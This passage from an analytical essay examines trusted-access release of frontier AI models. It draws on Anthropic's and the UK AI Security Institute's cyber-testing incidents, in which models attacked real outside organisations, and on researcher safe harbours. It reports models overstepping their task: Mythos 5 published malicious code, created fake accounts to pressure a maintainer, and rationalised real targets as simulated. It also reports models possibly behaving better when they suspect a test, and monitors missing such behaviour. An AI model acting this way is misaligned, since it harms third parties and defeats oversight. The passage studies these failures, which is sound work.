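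Protecting researchers' accounts from bans is harder, because bans would do little to stop persistent attackers if anyone could avoid one by claiming to do research. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility if those researchers misuse their access. This would reduce the developer's power to choose its critics, but each university would need to vet its own people, as partner companies do.

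Protection has spread slowly since then. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) took the idea to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, noting that Congress encourages protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI testing. CyberScoop reported that it builds on a US Justice Department policy against charging good-faith security researchers. But it protects researchers only when they test systems belonging to organisations that have adopted it, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*.

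### The UK institute and Mythos 5.1

Government testers usually get much deeper access than academics. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and data from its classifiers. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company changed some of its defences because of what the researchers found.

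The UK AI Security Institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September 2026. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations, and that it was working with the US government to include more partners, some of them abroad.

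A possible reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, wrote that the stated aim was to secure American systems first. The White House reversed its position by 11 October. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that the US government's order had prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. The first reports in September gave no cause for the restriction.

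A US official told Politico that American review came first for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with the institute's other work. The institute had tested Mythos 5 while Anthropic was restricting that model to selected US organisations, and it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same week Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. The policy may have changed over the summer, or the two companies may have understood it differently.

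*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico report and the reversal. If Butcher is right about the cause, the institute had been without access to Mythos 5.1 for about six weeks by then. The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it depends on the goodwill of companies and, judging by this case, of the US government.

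The missed test also mattered for the public version, because Fable 5.1 has the same weights and the institute had come closer than other testers to a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. METR did test the September models, and its findings supported Anthropic's view that they posed a low risk of automating AI research. Those findings don't show whether an attacker could get past the cyber safeguards. The institute could still find flaws after the release, but Anthropic would then be fixing them while people were using the model.

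### Friendly testers and dangerous access

Critics say developers choose testers who are unlikely to embarrass them. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI's employees helped people get into its programmes, while others never heard back. Their evidence came from informal discussions among colleagues, which they acknowledge are an imperfect sample. This evidence doesn't show how often companies turn down critics because of their views.

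Even so, testers who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. METR's openly critical review of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026 shows that a tester with privileged access can still criticize a developer, but a small academic group with one source of access may be more cautious. Government institutes depend less on developers for money, but the UK case shows they can lose access for reasons unrelated to their findings.

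Developers reply that wide access spreads dangerous capabilities. Charnock and colleagues accept that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model in a cyberattack, and that leaked test results could show attackers how to get past safeguards. They think leaks are unlikely and precautions can probably keep the risk manageable, but they don't estimate how often leaks would occur.

Whether it is worth giving more outside groups access to a model depends partly on how they get it. Suppose a model has a serious flaw and each of 20 research groups has an independent 10% chance of finding it. Three groups together have a 27% chance, and all 20 have an 88% chance. If each group also has a 1% yearly chance of leaking its access, inviting all 20 instead of three raises the yearly chance of a leak from 3% to 18%. That is probably a good trade if the developer hosts the model and can cut off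 a leak within hours, but it would be a very bad one if each group held a copy of the weights.

The example overstates how much a small, friendly group can find, because testers with similar training and methods tend to miss the same flaws. It also overstates the risk of inviting more people, since many of them don't need access to dangerous abilities. For example, a group studying whether a model flatters its users can work with the cyber classifiers on. Developers could reasonably keep helpful-only versions for a few well-secured teams while giving many more researchers protected accounts and readings of the model's internals through a supervised service.

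### What special access shows about the public version

If skilled testers can't get dangerous help from an unrestricted version of a model, the public version probably can't give it either. The reverse inference is much weaker, because when testers fail to get such help from the public version, the model may lack the ability or its safeguards may have held for the time being. Charnock and colleagues warn that reporting only results with safeguards on can make a system look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak.

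When researchers fine-tune a model to bring out a hidden ability, they learn what someone who stole the weights might get from it, but a member of the public who can only send requests might never get the same result.

Misalignment found under special access is a warning about the public version too. The UK institute ran its July test with Fable 5's cyber safeguards disabled, so the test didn't measure how well they would have stopped an attack. But it gave Fable's users a reason to ask how the same model behaves when it works alone on a long task. A test that finds little or no misalignment is harder to interpret, because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. The evaluation group Apollo Research raised this concern about the low rates of deception it found in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

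Longer tests are more thorough, but Charnock and colleagues note that a developer may change a model so much during a 20-day evaluation that the results no longer describe the version it releases. Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose what access they had and which methods they used. Auditors of trusted-access models should also state which safeguards were on and whether they tested the same weights the public received.

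## What trusted users can do with a model that the public cannot

The people who tested Mythos 5 at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026 were about as trustworthy as users can be. They worked for a government and knew a great deal about the dangers of AI. The model still attacked strangers on the internet. Better background checks would not have prevented this, because no user intended any harm.

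Such cases belong to the accident term, N·a·A, in the formula for expected harm. Vetting hardly lowers a, the number of accidents per user, and trust usually raises A, the harm from each one. Suppose every user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful accident in a year. A million public users would have about 100 accidents, and 10,000 partner users would have about one. If the partner's accident does 100 times as much damage, because the model was working on a power grid rather than a school essay, the two groups do equal harm in total, and each trusted user is 100 times as risky as each member of the public.

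### Permissions that make mistakes worse

Delaney and colleagues analyse the dangers of AI companies' internal models in terms of means, motive and opportunity. They include released models that a company's own staff use with expanded access or fewer safety filters, which is close to what trusted partners get. Trust doesn't give a model a motive to do harm, but it adds to the means and the opportunity:

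| What a trusted user may have | How it raises the harm from an honest mistake or a misaligned model |
|---|---|
| Fewer refusals | Nothing interrupts a model that has misunderstood its task and started a real attack |
| Offensive tools | If the model picks the wrong target, the attack is more likely to work |
| Live networks | The model's actions reach other people's computers before anyone reviews them |
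| Privileged accounts | An administrator's login lets the model delete or copy data that an ordinary login can't reach |
| Laboratory equipment | A wrong instruction can produce a physical sample, which nobody can delete if it escapes |
| Large budgets | The model can work for days, in many copies, with more chances to go wrong |
| Authority over critical systems | Staff carry out a bad recommendation because it comes from someone entitled to give orders |

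Developers built cyber classifiers to stop malicious users, but the classifiers also block attacks that the model starts itself. When a developer relaxes them for an honest penetration tester, it also weakens a barrier against the model's own misbehaviour.

The permissions are also riskier in combination. An unrestricted model on a disconnected computer can do little damage beyond that computer, and a public model with internet access still has its classifiers. A trusted security team may have both an unrestricted model and a live network.

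### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic accidentally gave several models this combination in its tests. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations. In September, it added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

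All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside firm. The model had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional target. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. It was not told which systems it was allowed to attack. As is normal in such tests, Anthropic had switched off the cyber safeguards.

| Model | What it did | What the public would have lacked |
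|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database | The model, and a version without cyber safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, copied user data and deleted records | A version without cyber safeguards |
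| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it concluded they were real | The model, and a version without cyber safeguards |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | That version of the model, without cyber safeguards |

Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. After a closer look, it judged that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them single results from the incident without the preceding context. Anthropic also restarted the model partway through the incident with clearer signs that its surroundings were real. Mythos 5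 then admitted more often that it might do harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and assumed it was a permitted target. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. The research model stopped, but that may have been luck, since it kept attacking in most replays.

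Anthropic also tested which safeguards would have caught the incidents. Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. A slower monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the targets as simulated based on that reasoning. This is a problem for trusted access, where developers relax the classifiers and rely more on later monitoring. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

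Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, "where Claude is not being instructed to conduct a cyberattack". That is reasonable reassurance for the public, but it does not cover red teams, which apply for trusted access so that they can instruct Claude to conduct authorised attacks.

Other companies have had similar incidents. Meta disclosed in August that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had got into another company's systems during an outside firm's security test, and Google confirmed in September that one of its models had entered three outside systems during testing. Ordinary users of those companies' chatbots don't have a testing environment that directs a model to break into systems. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites both cases, along with OpenAI's, as evidence that the problem isn't confined to one developer.

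### The UK test and its replays

UK AISI provided an internet connection in its tests on purpose, whereas the connection in Anthropic's tests was a mistake. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under permissive conditions to find out what they can do. It ran a security exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, a rate of 21%, compared with about 1% for the other models together.

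In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) noted that the institute had not told the models to avoid the internet. The institute accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the incident, but The Record quoted it as saying that the incident was more severe than it had anticipated.

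Public users would not have had access to Mythos 5 or been free of cyber classifiers, though many do connect models to the internet. The institute cautioned that its test conditions do not reflect commercial use of Mythos 5. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* pointed out that the model was available only by invitation and came without Fable 5's classifiers. In that respect, the test setup was closer to a trusted partner's than to the public's.

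Järviniemi and colleagues at the institute then replayed the incident with simulated tools, so the model's actions could not affect anyone. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of the work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They let some copies of the model continue the task and asked others directly about the situation.

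With about four of the 16 added facts, most of Mythos 5's responses described an attack as harmful and outside the task. Even with all 16, the model continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25. The explicit prohibition therefore worked much better than facts that implied one.

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers on this point, it cited a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. In 12%, it treated the year, 2026, as suspicious. All the invalid reasons the researchers found favoured continuing. They suspect that training rewarded reasoning that let the model complete its tasks, but they don't know enough about its training to confirm this.

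To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the institute also built 100 simulated security exercises and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Share of runs with an attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
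| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The low rates for newer Claude models are encouraging but hard to interpret, because these models suspected far more often than Mythos 5 that they might be in a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. Some of the newer models' restraint may therefore be a response to the suspected test. GPT-6 Astra's rate may overstate how badly it would behave with real results, since it stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated.

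The rates also depend heavily on the exercise. Anthropic built a different simulation, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of those runs, and Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 each misbehaved in about 30%. For Mythos 5.1, that is 100 times the institute's rate. A partner can't use either figure to predict how often the model will misbehave in the partner's own work, but the comparison suggests that hard or impossible tasks are especially risky.

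When the newer Claude models did not complete an attack, they mostly reasoned that it was harmful or outside the task. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete one, they had mostly run into practical obstacles or expected to. Trusted users remove many such obstacles by supplying accounts, network access and money, so those three models could do more harm for these users than the table suggests.

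### Low risk because of limited ability

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February's report. In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

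Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Examples in that version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their conclusion is also about catastrophes, so it could still be true even if a model broke into a few companies.

The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited is weakest for the users who get the most capable model. A member of the public who asks Fable for an exploit gets an answer from an older model, while a red team gets Mythos at full strength and may let it work for days. If neither alignment training nor monitoring does much to keep the risk low, the red team has little protection left as the models improve. Anthropic has released two more versions of Mythos since July, the last month the report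 covers.

METR's later work suggests that the margin may already be narrow for AI-driven research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much deeper access, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from such research was low for the models of mid-July. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

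Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misalignment is less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use of its models than through the company's own use. This is plausible, because Anthropic's staff use models on the systems that train future models. But "external use" covers both a student using Fable and a team using Mythos to test a power grid. Even if the average risk across all customers is low, it could easily be much higher in the few organisations with the most dangerous permissions.

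### AI agents as insiders

A partner organisation vets its employees but then gives some of the same access to an AI agent, which nobody has vetted in the same way. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should treat such agents as potential insiders. Official US definitions require only that someone with authorised access does harm, "wittingly or unwittingly", and a model can do that whether or not it has anything like an intention.

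Pistillo and colleagues note that this access has grown quickly. The US military runs AI models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users, who can build agents that work with some of the most sensitive unclassified data. But most rules on insider threats refer to "a person" or "personnel", so programmes that continuously check employees may not cover the agents working alongside them. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that still work if the model evades both the tests and the monitoring.

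Much of their evidence comes from contrived experiments in which models resorted to blackmail, sabotage or leaks, and they acknowledge that models may not behave this way in real use. The summer's incidents, most of which came to light after they wrote, make the warning more credible, although Anthropic found no hidden goals or attempts at concealment in its four cases.

The claim that the risk from AI is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from humans goes too far, since there are at least two practical differences. One favours AI, because an investigator can rerun a model from the moment before it misbehaved, with different information each time, as the UK institute did, but can't do that with a corrupt employee.

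Unlike human employees, copies of a model share their faults. If an organisation has 1,000 employees, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of doing serious harm in a year, it should expect one case a year. Suppose it instead has 1,000 copies of a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault that makes every copy do harm. The expected number of cases is still one, but either none of the copies does harm or all 1,000 do. Two-person approval, one of the better defences against human insiders, also loses most of its value if the second approver is another copy of the same model.

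### Do experts contain mistakes better?

A defender of trusted access could reply that professionals notice and contain errors that the public would miss, and there is good evidence for part of this. The UK institute's security team spotted unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour. The institute and Anthropic also searched records that few members of the public would have kept. The institute's team checked around 40,000 older test records for similar behaviour, and Anthropic searched 481 million records and notified the organisations its models had entered.

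Experts can also give better instructions. A competent penetration tester agrees with the client on which systems to attack and can give the model that list. None of Anthropic's four exercises specified which systems the model could attack. In the UK replays, an explicit ban reduced Mythos 5's attacks from 25 in 25 to 3 in 25. Careful instructions may prevent many accidents, but a 12% failure rate is far too high for work on a hospital network.

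The experts took much longer to notice the problem than to contain it. According to the institute's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the activity ran from 25 to 28 July. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in January, but the company missed it in its first search and found it in August. Both organisations were running these tests to learn about the models, so they had more reason to watch closely than a bank's security team would. The open-source maintainer who stopped the worst UK attack had no special access.

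Trusted users' expertise also has to outweigh their extra permissions. Suppose a misbehaving agent does damage at a steady rate until someone stops it, and experts take three days to stop it while ordinary users take 30. With the same permissions, the experts' agent does a tenth as much damage. If the experts' permissions let it do damage ten times as fast, that advantage disappears. Administrator access to a payment system could easily increase the rate of damage by more than ten times.

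These incidents may make experts look worse than they are, because a partner that catches a bad action within a minute has no reason to publish it. Partners could settle this by reporting how often they stop an agent and how long they take to notice a bad action.

### Harm that a trusted user is authorised to do

In the cases so far, the trusted user meant well and something went wrong. But an intelligence agency may use a model exactly as it planned, within the law, and still harm a great many people. Vetting can't prevent this, because the agency is who it claims to be and may have described its purpose accurately.

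A government that discovers a flaw in widely used software can tell the maker, so it can be fixed for everyone, or keep the flaw secret to spy on enemies or attack them. The US National Security Agency reportedly used a flaw in Windows for more than five years before telling Microsoft. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's exploit, known as EternalBlue, in April 2017, a month after Microsoft had released a fix. Many computers still didn't have the fix in May, when the WannaCry ransomware used the exploit to spread to more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across England.

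The following month, Russian military hackers used the same exploit in NotPetya, an attack aimed at Ukraine. It spread far beyond its target and shut down the shipping company Maersk, among others. A former White House official put the total damage at $10 billion. The people who launched it were presumably following orders, so a check for rogue employees would have found none.

The argument for keeping some flaws secret is that intelligence agencies need them to watch terrorists and hostile states, which won't disclose the flaws they know about. The United States has an official process for weighing that benefit against the danger to the public. The danger depends partly on how soon someone else finds the same flaw. The RAND Corporation studied more than 200 exploits and estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile within a year.

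Models like Mythos probably raise that rate, because they let many more people search the same code. They also make it easy to build a stockpile of weaknesses. Pistillo and colleagues cite reports that the NSA has used limited-release AI models mainly to look for exploitable weaknesses. This use is defensive if the agency gets the weaknesses repaired, but the agency could equally stockpile them, and the model's developer may have no way to find out which it does.

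Surveillance raises a similar problem, which a rule against unlawful use doesn't solve. From 2006, a US court repeatedly approved the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme. For those nine years, the programme would have qualified under a supplier's "all lawful uses" policy because a court had approved it.

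### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, publicly disputed the meaning of lawful use. Anthropic had been supplying Claude to the department, which wanted the right to use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

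Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI models weren't yet reliable enough to control such weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. Amodei supported other military and intelligence work, including foreign intelligence, and said that as far as the company knew, the two exceptions had not hindered the military's use of Claude.

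The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It objected to letting a private company decide how the military may operate. A commander can't rely on a tool whose supplier might object in the middle of a crisis, and voters can't remove a company's chief executive. On this view, Congress and the courts should set the limits.

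After Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally used for suppliers that a foreign adversary could exploit. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's actions in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the label in a parallel case. Also in April, Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos despite the ban.

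OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February order. It said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, while accepting the principle of lawful use. One developer's refusal therefore limits a government only if other developers refuse too, just as a customer turned away by one DNA supplier can go to another.

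The Pentagon has the stronger case on who should decide about surveillance, because that is a political choice and Anthropic has no mandate to make it. But the phone-records programme shows how long the legal limits can remain uncertain, and a supplier is entitled to decline work in the meantime. Anthropic's case is stronger on autonomous weapons, because a manufacturer is well placed to know when its product is unreliable. The incidents it disclosed that summer supported its position, including one in which Claude had attacked the wrong company because the name was similar.

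## What a partner-only period shows and how long it can last

Suppose all 200 organisations in Project Glasswing use Mythos for a year and none of them causes an incident. That would be good evidence about those organisations but weak evidence about the public, partly because 200 is a small sample when incidents are rare.

### The rule of three

Assume, as in the leak formula, that each of n partners has the same independent chance p of an incident in a year, so that the chance of a clean year is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean year is compatible with many values of p, but a high value would make it unlikely. Statisticians usually draw the line at the value for which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

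(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 in this shortcut, known as the rule of three, is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996) rounded up. For 200 partners, a year without incidents shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3/200, or 1.5%, of partners like these would have an incident in a year. The true rate could still be well above zero. If it were 1%, the programme would still have a 13% chance of a year without incidents.

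Glasswing has not yet run for a full year. About 50 partners joined in April and 150 from June, for a total of at most 110 partner-years by early December. If none has had a leak so far, that would only put the yearly leak rate per partner below about 2.7%. The rule also applies only if the partners are independent. If one shared contractor determined whether all 200 had a leak, they would count as a single case, and a year without leaks would rule out only rates above 95%.

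Counting people instead of organisations gives a larger sample, but even 10,000 people are too few to confirm the worked example's assumption about how many users are malicious. If 10,000 partner employees use the model and none misuses it, the rule puts the share of misusers below about 1 in 3,300. Even if those employees were a random sample of the public, a public of a million could still include as many as 300 malicious users, three times the number assumed in the example. The developer would need a clean record from 30,000 people to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 is malicious, and from 300,000 to show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 is.

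### From partners to the public

Partner employees are far from a random sample, because Anthropic picked organisations with a lot to lose and those organisations picked their staff. In the worked example, a member of the public is ten times as likely to be malicious as a partner employee. A partner-only period can't test that ratio, because it includes no members of the public.

Partners and the public also face different safeguards. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports how Claude Opus 5.5 performed on 50 simulated security tasks. The public safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt, and those for Defense Access, the lowest vetted tier, blocked 46. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. A red team's clean record therefore doesn't show how well the public classifiers work,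 though if they are very good, the public version might be safer than that record suggests.

The record also leaves out misuse that nobody notices. If the developer catches only a fifth of incidents, a year with no detected misuse among 200 partners puts the rate below 7.5% instead of below 1.5%. The developer may catch an even smaller share among the security teams whose activity Anthropic doesn't store.

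A developer could run a better experiment by giving the public version to a random sample of ordinary users and enlarging the sample in steps, which would test the public safeguards on the kind of people who will use the model. But if 1 in 10,000 people is malicious, a sample of 10,000 would contain only one of them on average, and serious attackers might wait until they could count on having access. Red teams attack the safeguards on purpose, so they produce evidence about them much faster.

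### What partners do learn about the model

Findings about the model's abilities carry over well to a wider release. Anthropic reported in May that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multi-step attacks. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

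Results like these are a reason for caution about general release, because a model that can find 271 flaws for Mozilla could also find them for an attacker. The public version needs stronger safeguards if partners achieve more with the model.

A partner-only period can also reveal faults in the model's work. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They found that 91% were real but confirmed only 62% as high or critical, so the model tends to overstate severity. Anyone using the same model for similar work should expect the same tendency.

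But the size of the error depends on the code. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and by November he had assessed 34 of the 45 reports Anthropic had sent him. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that 19 of them weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. At the time, Anthropic claimed that 94.2% of its findings were real. Curl may be an unusually hard case because many people have already searched it, but a maintainer of similarly well-tested software would do better to plan for curl's figure than for the average.

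Data on mistaken blocks are useful if the requests come from the people the developer wants to serve. Anthropic's early figure for Fable 5, that safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, is an average over all kinds of users. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief found that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards much more often, and that ordinary terms such as "CVE" could set them off. Both can be right, because if 3% of sessions involved security work and the classifiers interrupted every one, that would add only three percentage points to the average. Partners' requests are therefore a better guide than the average to how often the public version would obstruct experts.

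### Why OpenAI released GPT-2 and Anthropic released Fable 5

When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, it gave everyone a weak version first, whereas in Glasswing Anthropic gave a strong model to selected organisations. OpenAI could therefore see how the public used its model, but only in a less capable version than the one it was deciding whether to release.

Most of what OpenAI learned between the stages concerned the model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's text. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, the next largest 6.72 and a medium-sized one 6.07, so the last step up in size made little difference to credibility. The Middlebury Institute's terrorism researchers showed that further training could make the model produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full version's text, which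 the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

All of this applied no matter who used the model, because OpenAI was about to publish the same weights the researchers had studied. The evidence about users was much weaker. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but it conceded that it couldn't be aware of every threat. It didn't have to rely on that evidence alone, because the findings about credibility already suggested that the full version would be little more dangerous than the previous one.

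In 2026 Anthropic based its decision about general release on different grounds, the strength of its safeguards. When it withheld Mythos Preview in April, it said a general release would depend on new safeguards. On 22 May it wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough for such models, and on 2 June it repeated that it had not yet developed them. A week later it released Fable 5 and said the safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release".

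Anthropic later explained the seemingly abrupt change by saying that, in the month before the launch, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Axios that the company had also tested the model with internal evaluations and attacks by its own and outside testers. In its announcement, Anthropic mentioned the partners' work as an example of the good such models could do, but did not present their conduct as evidence that the public would be safe.

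Anthropic was right to leave that argument out, as later events showed. By 12 June, three days after the release, the US government had learned that Amazon's researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon had been a Glasswing partner since April, but it could not have found this weakness through two months of honest work with Mythos Preview, because it had to test the version with the new classifiers.

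The schedule may still have been too tight. Anthropic said it wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, even if that meant blocking too much, and then had to replace a classifier within weeks. But Amazon's technique turned out to be minor, and a longer partner-only period would have helped only if Anthropic had used it to attack the public version.

### How long a capability stays scarce

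Withholding a model protects people only while attackers can't get an equivalent elsewhere. In April, Anthropic wrote that it wouldn't be long before such capabilities spread. In June, it expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

The most important date is when somebody releases a comparable model without effective safeguards, for example by publishing its weights, because that ends the scarcity for attackers. A rival model that is also restricted, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber is, doesn't end it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model capabilities, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. If the same lag applied to security work, a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview would have appeared around July 2026. But the estimate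 came from general benchmarks, which may be a poor guide to how well models write exploits.

GPT-2 is an early example of a model whose developer was still withholding it when others published a similar one. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates published their own model, the same size as the full version of GPT-2, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI didn't release its full version until November, so for the last three months of the restriction anyone could download a similar model.

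Within days of the Mythos announcement, security companies began testing whether other models had similar capabilities. Stanislav Fort works for AISLE, a company that builds security systems around AI models. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave small, cheap open-weight models the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, and found that the models reproduced much of Mythos Preview's analysis. He concluded that the system built around a model matters more than the model itself.

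Critics objected that Fort had made the task too easy. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the models had been told which code to examine and what kind of flaw to look for. In *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep then reported on tests that gave models less help. It wrote that models could reliably find the flaw from a precise description of how it works, and that Fort had given them such a description. Semgrep and AISLE both sell tools for finding flaws, so neither is a neutral judge. AISLE replied with *System Over Model*, which describes a simple scanner that searches a whole codebase.

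| What the models received | Who tested them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant code, with context | Fort | Recovered much of Mythos's analysis |
| The whole file | Semgrep | No model found the flaw correctly |
| Only the function containing the flaw | Semgrep | Closer, but none was reliable |
| A whole codebase, through a scanner | AISLE | Detected Mythos's FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests |

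False alarms matter as much as successes. A commenter in the forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* noted that Fort's models flagged the flaw in all 18 cases where there was one, but also flagged one in 12 of the 18 cases where there was none. If one function in 1,000 contained a dangerous flaw, a scanner with those error rates would flag it along with about 666 harmless functions. That would be too many false alarms for a volunteer maintainer, but an attacker with plenty of time and an automatic way to test each result could check them all.

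AISLE's second test is better evidence because nobody told the scanner where to look. The scanner worked with models using as few as 3.6 billion parameters at a time, and the maintainers of the FreeBSD operating system confirmed that it had also found new bugs. So it seems that by the spring of 2026 a patient attacker could find some of the flaws credited to Mythos with models that anyone could download.

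The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* covered two replication reports and noted that both left open the possibility that Mythos was better at building exploits. In the Amazon incident, every model Anthropic tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration exploit as Fable 5, but that was a single easy case. In Anthropic's much harder Firefox test, Opus 5 wrote about half as many exploits as Mythos 5.1.

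That difference also supports Anthropic's September decision to let the public use Fable 5.1 to find flaws but not to build exploits. This access was still fairly narrow. A month later, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said the safeguards on its public models, including Fable 5.1, blocked most cyber work.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

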